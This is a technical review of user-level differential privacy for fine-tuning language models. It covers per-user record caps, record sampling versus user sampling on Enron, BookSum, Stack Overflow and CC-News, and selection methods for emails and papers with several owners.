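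*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Mean Estimation under User-level Differential Privacy* (2024) estimates the mean by minimising the Huber loss instead of clipping. This loss grows with the square of small deviations but only in proportion to large ones, so a user far from the others has limited influence. The threshold between small and large deviations can depend on how many records a user has. The paper reports that this method is much less sensitive to unequal record counts and heavy tails than locating a cluster and clipping to it. By Lowy's comparison, however, it needs at least about d/ε users, where d is the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would need about a million users at ε = 1.

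Unequal record counts are also a problem in local differential privacy, where each person's device adds noise before sending anything. *Distribution-Aware Mean Estimation under User-level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) uses the distribution of record counts to choose which users to include and how wide to make the bins. It also pulls the estimate towards the centre of the chosen bin so that people with few records can contribute. *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025) lists unequal counts and differences between users as open problems in testing whether data follow a uniform distribution.

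## Measured losses in language-model fine-tuning

Averaging each user's gradients without the test for agreement is a practical alternative to deleting records, even when users don't agree. Two studies from 2024 compared these approaches by fine-tuning language models, which means continuing a public model's training on an organisation's own text.

### Record sampling and user sampling

Record sampling truncates the dataset before training:

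1. Keep at most τ records from each user and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the noise needed to protect any τ records.
3. At each step, draw a batch of records at random, whoever wrote them.
4. Clip each record's gradient to length C, add up the results, add noise and update the model.

User sampling keeps the whole dataset and limits each user's influence at every step:

1. Calculate the noise needed to protect one user, as if each user were a single record.
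2. At each step, draw a batch of users at random.
3. Draw up to G records from each of these users and average their gradients.
4. Clip each user's average to length C, add up the results, add noise and update the model.

With τ = 10, record sampling permanently deletes 5,039 of the 5,049 emails from the Enron sender with the most emails. With G = 10, user sampling can draw ten different emails each time it selects that sender, so training may use many more of them. For a given batch of users and clipping length C, G doesn't affect the noise, because each user's average gradient is clipped to a length of at most C.

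### What a cap costs on the Enron emails

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The table shows the model's perplexity on test emails after fine-tuning with record sampling on a random selection of each sender's emails. Lower perplexity is better.

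| Cap | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.00 | 30.13 | 32.01 | 35.67 |
| 5 | 19.88 | 28.74 | 30.92 | 34.26 |
| 10 | 19.53 | 28.51 | 31.45 | 35.23 |

In the runs without noise, which isolate the effect of removing records, lowering the cap from 10 to 2 raises perplexity by 18 per cent. Most of that increase comes from lowering the cap below 5. Privacy noise has a much larger effect. At a cap of 10, perplexity is 80 per cent higher with ε = 1 than without noise.

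Noise also makes the choice of cap less important. Without noise, a cap of 2 is 3.47 points worse than a cap of 10. The gap falls to 1.62 points at ε = 8 and 0.44 points at ε = 1. The largest cap is best without noise and at ε = 8, but a cap of 5 is best at ε = 3 and ε = 1. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between more varied text and more noise.

Part of this pattern may be due to chance. In user sampling, the noise doesn't depend on the number of records per user, yet perplexity at ε = 1 was 34.37 with two records, 35.02 with five and 34.01 with ten. These differences are about as large as those between caps in record sampling.

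If a sender had fewer emails than the cap, the experiment's software also drew some of them more than once to reach it. At a cap of 10, a sender with one email therefore supplied ten copies of it. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may have made record sampling perform worse.

Repeating records also gave every sender the same share of the training data at every cap, so the improvement from 23.00 to 19.53 comes from having more distinct emails. The experiment can't show how truncation bias changes with the cap.

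The cap mattered less on the BookSum summaries. Without noise, raising the cap from 2 to 50 lowered perplexity from 26.07 to 25.43. At ε = 1, all five caps tested gave perplexities between 27.30 and 27.54. The choice of model made a much larger difference, as GPT-2 large had a perplexity of 19.28 with a cap of 2 at ε = 1.

### Selection rules and the head-to-head test

When each sender was capped at 10 emails, keeping the longest ones gave slightly better results than keeping a random selection. Perplexity fell from 35.23 to 34.95 at ε = 1, from 31.45 to 31.32 at ε = 3, and from 28.51 to 28.23 at ε = 8. Chua and colleagues suggest that longer emails are more informative. On BookSum, no rule was consistently best, and the largest difference between rules at any ε was 0.09.

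User sampling doesn't have to keep records separate, so Chua and colleagues also tried joining all of a user's records into one document and drawing a random passage from it each time that user was sampled. On the emails at ε = 1, this gave a perplexity of 34.01, compared with 34.22 for random whole emails and 34.47 for the longest ones. Keeping the longest emails did worst of the three with user sampling, although it had helped with record sampling.

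For the final comparison, they tuned other settings, such as the batch size and learning rate, separately for each method.

| ε | Enron, record sampling | Enron, user sampling | BookSum, record sampling | BookSum, user sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

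User sampling gave lower perplexity than record sampling in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.2. The paper appears to report the BookSum result for a cap of 10 at ε = 1 twice, with perplexities of 27.31 and 27.45, so differences of about 0.1 may not be meaningful. On the emails at ε = 8, record sampling had a perplexity of 28.23 in the earlier test of selection rules, which is lower than either result in the final comparison.

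Record sampling is easier to set up, and with differences this small, convenience could reasonably decide between the two methods on datasets like these.

### How much noise record sampling needs

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) made record sampling more competitive by calculating more precisely how much noise it needs. The calculation accounts for how rarely a user's records end up in the same batch. If a user has ten records and each has a 1 per cent chance of selection, a batch contains none of them about 90.4 per cent of the time, one about 9.1 per cent, and two or more only 0.4 per cent.

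The number of a user's records in a batch, K, follows a binomial distribution with τ trials and selection probability p. In the worst case, all K gradients have length C and point in the same direction, so they shift the batch's sum by KC. Measured in units of C, the question is how well an attacker could distinguish these two distributions after seeing every training step:

- N(0, σ²), if the user is absent
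- N(K, σ²) with K ~ Binomial(τ, p), if the user is present.

Here N(a, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation σ. Charles and colleagues prove that this comparison gives the exact worst-case guarantee. Chua and colleagues used the generic group-privacy formula in an early version of their paper, then switched to this tighter calculation.

### Why the better method depends on the data

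Suppose an organisation has enough compute for 1,024 gradients per step. Record sampling uses 1,024 separate records, while user sampling might use four records from each of 256 users. If a user's four gradients are identical, their average is the same length as each one, so that user counts for as much as four records whenever selected. Record sampling spreads the same expected influence over more batches, which usually requires less noise.

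If a user's four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their average is half as long as each one. User sampling can then halve the clipping threshold without clipping the average, which also halves the noise. With G such gradients, the noise falls by a factor of √G. User sampling therefore works best when each person's records are varied.

Charles and colleagues calculated how much noise record sampling and user sampling would need for 1,024 users with 32 records each. When each user's gradients were identical, record sampling needed less noise in nearly all settings. When each user's gradients were perpendicular to one another, user sampling often needed less, especially if ε was small or the organisation could compute many gradients per step.

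### Tests on Stack Overflow and CC-News

The same paper also compared the methods on much larger datasets, using a model with 350 million parameters. The Stack Overflow dataset has 135.8 million questions and answers from 342,477 people. CC-News has 661,600 training articles from 7,417 websites, with each website counted as one user. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on public web text after removing anything that closely resembled either dataset.

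The comparison of user sampling and record sampling covered 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 gradients per step. On Stack Overflow, user sampling did at least as well as record sampling in every setting, and its advantage was largest when ε was small and the number of gradients was large. On CC-News, user sampling did better in many settings, again mainly with small ε or many gradients. Both methods always improved on the model without fine-tuning.

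A 2025 summary by two of the researchers, Ganesh and Charles, differs from the paper on one result. According to the summary, user sampling was not the better method on CC-News when privacy was stronger, whereas the paper reports that user sampling did especially well there at small ε. Both report that record sampling is more competitive when little computing power is available.

Extra computing power helps user sampling more than record sampling because an organisation can use it either to draw more users per batch or to average more records from each user and reduce the clipping length. Record sampling can only use larger batches, which bring diminishing returns.

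Having more users helps record sampling more. Charles and colleagues tested this by calculating the noise as if CC-News had 7,417, 74,170 or 741,700 websites, while training on the same articles. Their main CC-News results use the middle figure, which is ten times the real number. These results show what might happen with a larger dataset, and the stated ε doesn't apply to the websites actually used.

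The guarantees in both 2024 studies may also be weaker than stated, because the privacy calculations assume that each batch is an independent random sample, whereas the software shuffled the data and went through it in order. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the true ε can be up to four times the calculated value in such cases. They accept this shortcut for comparing methods in research but advise against it for real user data.

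### Why the median can work as a cap

Fine-tuning a large model is expensive, so an organisation can't try many caps and keep the best. For record sampling, Charles and colleagues recommend setting the cap at the median number of records per user. In their tests, caps of about 128 on Stack Overflow (median 183) and 16 on CC-News (median 16) worked well across different privacy levels and computing budgets.

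This rule came from experiments, but a short calculation suggests why it works. Let B be the expected number of records in a batch and n_τ the number of records left after truncation. Each remaining record has a B/n_τ chance of selection, so a user at the cap of τ records has an average of Bτ/n_τ records in a batch. The more records such a user has per batch, the more noise is needed.

At a cap of 1, this average is B/N. If the cap τ is the median, at least half the users keep τ records each, so n_τ is at least τN/2. The average is then at most 2B/N, twice the value at a cap of 1, however large the median is. On Stack Overflow, the organisation can keep up to 183 posts per person instead of one while at most doubling the average number of posts each of the heaviest users has in a batch. With no cap, the person with 194,200 posts would appear about 490 times as often as at a cap of 1.

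A higher percentile gives a weaker limit. At the 90th percentile, only a tenth of users are sure to reach the cap, so the average can be up to ten times B/N.

The median is a poor cap on records per user for a published total, because every deleted record makes the total too low. A language model, however, can often learn the same vocabulary and grammar from the records that remain. Deleting records may also do little harm if training would never have reached them. A cap at the median leaves at least 31 million Stack Overflow posts, while the model processed only about 10 million in training (10,000 steps at 1,024 gradients per step).

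That argument doesn't apply to CC-News. A cap of 16 leaves at most 118,672 of the 661,600 articles, and training goes through them about 17 times even with the smallest computing budget. The median still worked well, perhaps because the lower noise outweighed the lost variety.

The Enron results are an exception to the rule of capping at the median, since a cap of 5 gave lower perplexity than the median of 2 at every ε tested. This may be because emails were repeated to reach the cap. Every sender then had the same number of records, so raising the cap above the median didn't increase the heavy senders' share. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the median as a suggested value that practitioners can tune further.

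An organisation has to estimate the median privately, as with any cap based on the data. Charles and colleagues note that existing algorithms do this well.

### Choosing the number of records in user sampling

In user sampling, the organisation has to divide its computing budget between more users per batch and more records per user. Charles and colleagues predict which will reduce the noise more:

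1. Start with one record from each of 32 users.
2. Estimate how much doubling the records per user would shorten a typical user's average gradient. The experiments used the pre-trained model and 128 random users for this.
3. Calculate how much doubling the number of users would reduce the noise in the batch average.
4. Double whichever number gives the larger reduction, and repeat until the budget is used up.

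The method requires no trial training runs. On both datasets, its results were close to those of the best combination found by testing many options. For most budgets, it did as well as a procedure that had access to the final result of each doubling before choosing.

It was usually best to add users to the batch before taking more records from each one. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, this meant increasing the batch to 512 users before taking a second record from anyone. At every budget tested, the best setting had at least ten times as many users as records per user.

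Earlier Stack Overflow experiments used 256 records from each of 1,000 users because they simulated training across people's phones, where communication is slow. Charles and colleagues got better results with 64 records from each of 4,096 users, using about the same amount of computation.

The second step of the method is not private, because it measures gradients from real users without adding noise. Charles and colleagues acknowledge this, say that tuning the clipping length on private data this way is common, and leave a private version to other work.

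### Heavy users still lose influence

User sampling doesn't permanently delete any records, but it gives every selected user the same maximum influence. In the example archive of light and heavy senders, it produces the same mix before clipping as a cap of 10, so the average weight of trading emails is 0.206 instead of 0.502.

User sampling therefore avoids the loss of record variety that truncation causes, but keeps the bias. Record sampling with a cap at the median allows heavy users slightly more influence, up to twice the average user's share. Charles and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that a high cap may over-represent users with many records. Which effect counts as a bias depends on whether the model should serve the average record or the average user.

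The test data could hide much of the harm to heavy contributors. The CC-News test set contained the first tenth of each website's articles, up to 32. The largest website supplied about 3.7 per cent of the training articles before truncation but at most 0.07 per cent of the test articles, so a model could predict that website's articles badly with little effect on its average score. The Stack Overflow test had no such limit, but neither 2024 study reports separate results for heavy and light users.

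Clipping can add another bias. Suppose nine users have gradients of length 1 in one direction and a tenth user has a gradient of length 10 in the opposite direction. The true average has length 0.1 and points in the tenth user's direction. Clipping every gradient to length 1 gives an average of length 0.8 in the other direction, so the model moves the wrong way. A higher clipping length reduces this bias but requires more noise.

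Record sampling and user sampling both clip gradients, but user sampling averages them first, which tends to make their lengths more similar. User sampling was therefore less sensitive to the clipping length in Chua and colleagues' BookSum tests. At ε = 1, across four clipping lengths from 0.01 to 10 and three batch sizes, perplexity ranged from 27.41 to 27.58 with record sampling and from 27.28 to 27.36 with user sampling.

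Averaging shortens some users' gradients more than others'. If a user's gradients are perpendicular, an average of 64 is only an eighth as long as a single one. Clipping may therefore shorten the gradients of people with one record more than those of people with many, which would shift some influence back towards heavy users.

### Larger models and synthetic data

Later work has used larger models, but it gives little direct evidence about caps. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DP from the start instead of only during fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) studies how performance depends on model size, data and computing power. Its experiments best represent user-level DP with a fixed number of users and an endless supply of text from each. In the Enron dataset, by contrast, half the senders have at most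 two emails.

Organisations also fine-tune language models on private text with DP to generate synthetic text that they can share or use to train other models. The DP guarantee also covers this text, because generating it doesn't use the original data again. But generating more text doesn't restore what truncation removed, so the synthetic text can carry the same bias.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend considering more than one record per user for synthetic data, because this gives a larger and more varied dataset. They warn that people with more records may supply better data, so a severe cap could reduce quality. Their advice on private fine-tuning draws on studies of models with up to 13 billion parameters, and they leave open whether it applies to much larger ones.

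Record sampling is easier with the available software. In their July 2026 survey, Ponomareva and colleagues say that none of the well-known libraries for private training offers user sampling. To use it, an organisation has to track who wrote each record, build batches by user and change how the software clips gradients.

Training software often saves computing time by packing several short texts into one long sequence, which may combine emails from different people. Standard DP-SGD then clips the gradient of the whole sequence, so the original limit on each user's records may no longer match the assumptions in the privacy calculation. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning packing off when using standard private fine-tuning software.

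### Training across people's phones

Federated learning works much like user sampling. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data, clips the total change to a fixed maximum length and sends it to a server. The server combines the changes from many phones and adds noise. Clipping limits each phone's influence without deleting any records, but it can still under-represent people with a lot of data. Google has used federated learning with user-level DP to train language models for its phone keyboard.

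A server can't sample phones at random, because they may take part only when idle, charging and on an unmetered network. These systems therefore use DP-FTRL, a training method whose privacy guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling. It adds noise that is correlated across rounds, and each phone has to wait a minimum number of rounds before taking part again.

Computing power is more limited on phones than in a data centre. Ponomareva and colleagues report that current systems can reliably train models with fewer than 100 million parameters on phones. An organisation can instead train a very small private model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and use it to select useful text generated by a large public model. It can then train a larger model on the selected text in a data centre.

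### Better public data

An organisation can also reduce the utility lost to privacy by starting from a model that already handles similar text. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, tested this on about 80,000 Enron emails from 148 people. They used only sent mail, to avoid emails with several authors, and protected each person's emails as a whole.

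Their method sets aside some people and uses their emails to choose a mixture of 16 public text collections. It takes a limited number of emails from each selected person, averages their gradients, clips the average and adds noise. The researchers then trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on this mixture and fine-tuned it privately on the other people's emails.

| Public training data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
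|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 19.88 | 19.18 | 18.24 |
| Privately chosen mixture | 16.78 | 16.44 | 15.71 |

At ε = 1, the chosen mixture lowered perplexity by 3.10 points. Weakening the guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 5 with the equal mixture lowered it by only 1.64 points. The chosen mixture helped even though selecting it used 30 per cent of the private data, leaving 70 per cent for fine-tuning. Using less data for selection gave worse perplexity, 17.52 at 20 per cent and 17.97 at 10 per cent.

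These perplexities aren't comparable with those of Chua and colleagues, who used a different model and selection of emails. The people in this experiment wrote about 540 emails each on average, so the results don't show how well the method works when most users have only one or two.

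## Records that belong to several people

The Enron experiments so far mostly treat each email as belonging only to its sender, but an email can also reveal information about its recipients. *It's My Data Too* gives the example of a message in which Alice hopes that Bob is recovering well from surgery. If 50 colleagues send Bob similar messages, each message counts as only one record toward its sender's cap. A model could learn about the surgery from the 50 messages, even though its training satisfies user-level DP for every sender.

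The paper's solution is to attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients. The email then counts towards each of their caps, just as a co-authored paper counts towards every author's cap. This still doesn't cover everything written about a person. For example, an email between Carol and Dave about Bob's surgery doesn't count towards Bob's cap. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that full protection would require a dataset that correctly identifies every person connected with each record, and such datasets almost never exist.

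### A joint choice

An example from *It's My Data Too* shows why shared records have to be selected jointly. Four people exchange five emails:

1. Alice and Bob
2. Alice, Bob and Carol
3. Bob and Dave
4. Bob and Carol
5. Carol and Dave

Suppose the cap is τ = 2 and each person chooses the first two emails they are on. Together they choose all five emails, so keeping every chosen email would leave Bob with four, which exceeds the cap. Keeping only the emails chosen by all of their owners would respect the cap, but only emails 1 and 2 would remain.

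The paper instead uses a greedy algorithm, which takes one record at a time and never reconsiders:

1. Sort the records by number of owners, with the fewest first.
2. Go through the list and keep each record unless one of its owners already has τ records.

Email 2 moves to the end because it has three owners. The algorithm keeps emails 1 and 3, skips email 4 because Bob already has two, keeps email 5, and skips email 2. No method could keep more than three emails, because any four of them include at least three of Bob's.

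### How one person affects other people's records

With a cap of 1, the same algorithm keeps emails 1 and 5. If Alice leaves, emails 1 and 2 disappear. The algorithm now keeps email 3, which brings Bob and Dave to the cap, so it skips email 5. Alice's departure has removed an email between Carol and Dave from the kept set and added one between Bob and Dave, although she was on neither.

The effect can spread much further. Suppose 1,001 people stand in a line and each exchanges one email with the next person, for 1,000 emails in total. With a cap of one email per person, the algorithm goes down the line and keeps the 500 odd-numbered emails. If the first person leaves, it keeps the 500 even-numbered emails instead. One person's departure replaces the entire training set, even though nobody had more than two emails, so the privacy argument for ordinary truncation fails in this case.

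### Fixed-graph differential privacy

*It's My Data Too* avoids this problem by changing the definition of neighbouring datasets. Each record consists of its content x_i, such as the text of an email, and its set of owners e_i. The paper compares two guarantees:

- **Node DP:** one dataset is the other without user u and every record that u owns.
- **Fixed-graph DP:** both datasets have the same records with the same owners, but the content of any record that u owns may differ.

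The names come from a graph in which people are the nodes and records are the links between them. Under fixed-graph DP, a model would be nearly the same if someone replaced the text of every email Bob ever sent or received. The guarantee doesn't hide who wrote to whom.

The greedy algorithm uses only the owners, so it selects the same emails from both neighbouring datasets, and at most τ of them have different text. DP-SGD can then use the same noise calculation as record sampling, which protects any τ records.

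However, the algorithm must not use the text of emails to choose which ones to keep. Keeping each person's longest emails is safe when each email has one owner. But if emails have several owners, changing the length of Bob's emails could change which of them the algorithm keeps, and therefore which of Carol's and Dave's emails it keeps.

User sampling isn't an alternative here, because an email from Alice to Bob would enter both people's average gradients. Changing Bob's emails would therefore also change the averages of everyone who corresponded with him.

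### What the weaker guarantee leaves exposed

Who wrote to whom can be private. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) describes a messaging platform that trains a model to predict which pairs of users are likely to communicate. An attacker could query the model on Bob paired with each other user, then infer his contacts from the highest scores. This could work even if every message had the same public text, so fixed-graph DP doesn't prevent it. Node DP prevents it because the model has to be nearly the same without Bob and all his conversations.

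The selection can also reveal that someone is in the data. Suppose that, in the line of 1,001 people, all the odd-numbered emails are about trading and none of the even-numbered ones are. The model would be trained only on emails about trading if the first person were in the data, and only on the other emails if that person were not.

This leak requires the content of the emails to match their position in the line. *It's My Data Too* calls the known examples of such failures extremely brittle and practical attacks on this kind of algorithm quite unlikely. Shuffling the emails before selection would usually limit the damage here, because a change passes from one email to the next only while they appear in the same order as in the line. Shuffling makes the leak less likely but doesn't establish node DP.

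### Why the best selection is hard to find

Keeping more records reduces the noise, so the natural aim is to keep as many as the cap allows. *It's My Data Too* proves that finding the largest such set is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, which is to find the largest set of points in a network with no line between any two of them. This becomes a selection problem when each point is a record and each line is a user who owns the two records at its ends, with a cap of 1 record per user.

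Two records now share an owner exactly when a line joins their points. A selection respects the cap only if no two of its records share an owner, so it corresponds to a set of points with no lines between them. An efficient way to find the largest selection would therefore also solve the original problem. Finding the largest selection remains hard even if no record has more than three owners.

### The test on scientific papers

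The researchers tested the greedy algorithm on abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, treating each paper's authors as its owners. Of the 1.7 million training abstracts, the algorithm kept 370,019 (about 22 per cent) with a cap of 2 and 475,831 (28 per cent) with a cap of 3.

To see how many more a better method could keep, they wrote the problem as an integer linear program. It is like the linear program for counting triangles, except that each record's weight must be 0 or 1. A solver found selections of 374,663 abstracts for a cap of 2 and 482,128 for a cap of 3, but didn't finish for higher caps. The greedy algorithm kept about 98.7 per cent as many in both cases. Its selection required at most 1.25 per cent more noise and raised the model's test loss by at most 0.25 per cent.

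Most of the data loss therefore comes from the cap and shared ownership, so a better algorithm could recover little of it. A paper with ten authors counts once towards each author's cap, so it uses as much of the total allowance as ten papers by different single authors, which would provide ten records instead of one. Any method designed to keep as many records as possible will favour papers with few authors.

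### Measuring the selection bias

The researchers measured the effect of this preference by fine-tuning BERT-Tiny, a small language model, to predict missing words in abstracts. They compared the greedy selection with a random selection of the same number of abstracts, using the same amount of noise. They didn't apply the cap to the random selection, so it didn't have the same privacy guarantee. But because size and noise were equal, any difference in accuracy had to come from which abstracts the model learned from.

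The greedy selection raised test loss about as much as dividing ε by √2 or more. At ε = 8, for example, using it is like training on an unbiased selection at ε = 5.7 or less.

A random selection from papers with more authors than the median did at least as well as a random selection from all papers. This suggests papers with many authors are better training data, perhaps because their abstracts differ in quality or subject. The greedy selection also gives less weight to prolific authors, as any cap does, but the experiment doesn't measure that effect separately.

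The ε values in these tests ranged from 4 to 64, and most were above 10, where the formal guarantee means little on its own. The researchers also calculated the noise for batches at least four times as large as those they used, to imitate training with more computing power. The stated ε values therefore don't describe the guarantees of the models they trained, but the comparison between selections is still informative.

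### Why correcting the bias didn't help

To reduce the bias, the researchers divided the papers into those with few authors and those with many. Their modified algorithm alternates between the groups, for example considering one paper with few authors and then five with many. They tried 80 combinations of dividing line and ratio, all with a cap of 3. For training, they used only the combinations that no other combination beat on both the number of records and the average number of authors.

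On arXiv, the largest selection gave the best results at every ε tested, even though its bias was left uncorrected. A paper with many authors counts toward each author's cap, so including more of these papers leaves fewer records overall and requires more noise. The random selection in the earlier comparison avoided this loss of records only by breaking the cap. The bias does reduce utility, but these corrections lost more utility than they recovered.

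Correction did help in some tests with simulated data. The researchers generated between 125,000 and 8 million records, with two owners each on average, and trained logistic regression models to predict a yes-or-no label. They made the relationship between the features and the label depend on the number of owners, so a model trained on a selection with too few owners per record would learn the wrong relationship. Choosing the best balance between size and bias improved accuracy by a non-negligible amount. But further correction brought diminishing returns, even when the effect of the number of owners was made ten times stronger.

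### Copies of records

After the greedy algorithm's first pass through the list, some people still have unused places. The algorithm can fill some of these with second copies of records it has already kept, by going through the list again until it can add nothing more. With a cap of 3, it first keeps emails 1, 3, 4 and 5. Bob then has no places left, but Carol and Dave have one each, so the algorithm adds a second copy of email 5.

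Each copy counts towards the cap, so the privacy guarantee is the same. The larger dataset needs less noise, but it gives more weight to people with few records. The table shows the effect on the arXiv selection.

| Cap | Method | Records, no copies | Records, with copies | Different papers, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Greedy | 370,019 | 442,902 | 370,019 |
| 2 | Integer program | 374,663 | 462,001 | 231,335 |
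| 3 | Greedy | 475,831 | 651,409 | 475,831 |
| 3 | Integer program | 482,128 | 692,943 | 231,429 |

With copies allowed, the integer program selects more records but far fewer different papers. It includes nearly every selected paper as many times as the cap allows, so raising the cap from 2 to 3 adds copies and almost no new papers. Models trained on its selection were worse than those trained on the greedy selection, which considers every paper once before copying any. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of a selection's quality when copies are allowed.

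On the arXiv dataset, adding copies to the greedy selection improved the model at every ε and every cap tested. In the simulated data, copies helped only when ε was below about 1, or about 2 if a few people owned many of the records. At higher ε, the noise was low enough that the added bias mattered more. Repeated emails may have made record sampling worse in the Enron experiments, so practitioners probably have to decide for each dataset whether to add copies.

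### Selecting records on many machines

The greedy algorithm has to consider records one at a time, which is slow for very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* presents a version that many machines can run at once. Each round works as follows:

1. Every user with places left proposes that number of their remaining records, starting with those they rank highest.
2. The algorithm keeps each record that all its owners have proposed.
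3. It removes the other records of anyone who has reached the cap.

Suppose the cap is 2 and everyone ranks the five emails in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. Alice proposes emails 1 and 2, Bob 1 and 3, Carol 4 and 5, and Dave 3 and 5. Emails 1, 3 and 5 have each been proposed by all their owners, so the algorithm keeps these three after one round. The greedy algorithm selected the same three emails.

If everyone uses the same ranking, a record that all its owners propose would still fit under the cap even if the algorithm kept every remaining record ranked above it, so the greedy algorithm would keep it too. With enough rounds, the two methods therefore always select the same records from the same ranking. Stopping early can only leave some of those records out.

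By default, the distributed algorithm ranks records at random instead of putting those with the fewest owners first. This should weaken the preference for records with few owners, but it may also keep fewer records. The paper reports no experiments measuring the size of either effect. The algorithm also allows each user to have a different ranking, for example one based on weights. For fixed-graph DP, those weights must not depend on the records' content.

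### Forming batches from shared records

Once the records have been selected, training can often use less noise overall if the noise in one step partly cancels the noise in earlier ones. DP-FTRL, the method used for phone keyboards, works this way. A variant called BandMF correlates the noise over b consecutive steps. Its privacy analysis is simplest when each person's records appear in at most one of any b consecutive batches.

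Random batches would reduce the noise further, but earlier ways of combining them with BandMF don't suit shared records. One divides the users into b groups and draws each batch from a single group, so it discards every record whose owners are in different groups. If every pair of users shares one record, only about 1/b of the records remain. Another assigns each record to a random position in a repeating cycle of batches, but the time to calculate its privacy guarantee grows exponentially with the cap.

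*Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) offers a method that avoids both problems. At each step, the method draws each record independently with a fixed probability. It then leaves out any drawn record that shares an owner with a record drawn in the previous b − 1 steps. If b = 4 and the method draws email 1 at step 10, no email involving Alice or Bob can enter the batches at steps 11 to 13.

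A drawn record blocks later records even if the method left it out of its batch. Other people's records can therefore keep Bob's emails out of a batch but never let more in, so the privacy calculation can assume the worst case, in which Bob shares his emails with nobody. If only records that were used could block others, leaving out one of Bob's emails early might let more of them in later. Dong and Ganesh conjecture that the same guarantee would hold under that rule, but they haven't proved it.

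They tested the method by fine-tuning a small BERT model on arXiv abstracts, after removing all papers with a single author. They used the greedy selection with copies and a cap of 2, which left about 300,000 records. Averaged over 30 runs, DP-SGD had the lowest test loss at ε = 1. From ε = 2 to 16, the new method beat both DP-SGD and BandMF without random batches. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, DP-SGD always beat correlated noise on arXiv.

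The method may add to the bias against papers with many authors, because any author's other papers can block them. Suppose every author has one other selected paper, each record has a 0.4 per cent chance of being drawn, and b = 32. The method would then leave out a two-author paper about 31 per cent of the times it was drawn, and a ten-author paper about 75 per cent. The reported losses are averages over all test papers, so they don't show whether this made the model worse on papers with many authors.

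### Training with full node privacy

*It's My Data Too* left open whether node DP could match the accuracy of its fixed-graph methods. Bobocea and Smith show that it can for modest models when every record has exactly two owners. Their method relies on the fact that a total can stay stable even when the selected records change. In the line of 1,001 people, removing the first person changes every selected email, but the algorithm still keeps 500.

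The number of selected emails about trading isn't stable in that example, since it falls from 500 to 0. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (2026) solves this by processing records in decreasing order of value. If emails about trading have value 1 and all others 0, the algorithm processes the trading emails first and selects 500 of them with the first person present and 499 without. In general, if values lie between 0 and 1, adding or removing one person changes the total value of the selected records by at most the cap.

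Training requires a sum of gradients, which are long lists of positive and negative numbers. Bobocea and Smith first spread each gradient over a longer list so that no single number is very large. For each position in the list, they select records separately for the positive and negative values, add up the results, and add noise, so a record may count towards some positions and not others. They repeat this at every training step.

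They compared this with a fixed-graph method on two datasets. One has 160,000 comments that Wikipedia users left when voting on who should become an administrator. The task is to predict the vote from the comment. The other has 50,000 Reddit comments to sort into nine types, such as questions and jokes. The two methods were about equally accurate across the privacy levels tested. The researchers did not use differential privacy when choosing settings such as the learning rate, so the guarantees cover each training run but not the choice of settings.

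The best caps were again far below the largest number of records per person. At a privacy level equivalent to ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, the best cap for the Wikipedia votes was between 4 and 26, depending on the measure of accuracy, while one user was involved in 1,260 votes. For Reddit, the best cap was 1 or 2, while the largest number of records per person was 176.

The main drawback is slower training, which took about 4 minutes instead of 11 seconds on the Wikipedia votes and more than 5 hours instead of 9 minutes on Reddit. The Reddit model has only 27,017 parameters, but each training step makes selections for 65,536 positions and temporarily stores about 11 gigabytes of data. The method also has to use the whole dataset at every step, because the proof doesn't cover random batches.

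The proof doesn't extend to records with more than two owners either. So there is still no practical way to train a model with full node privacy on emails to several recipients or papers by three or more authors.
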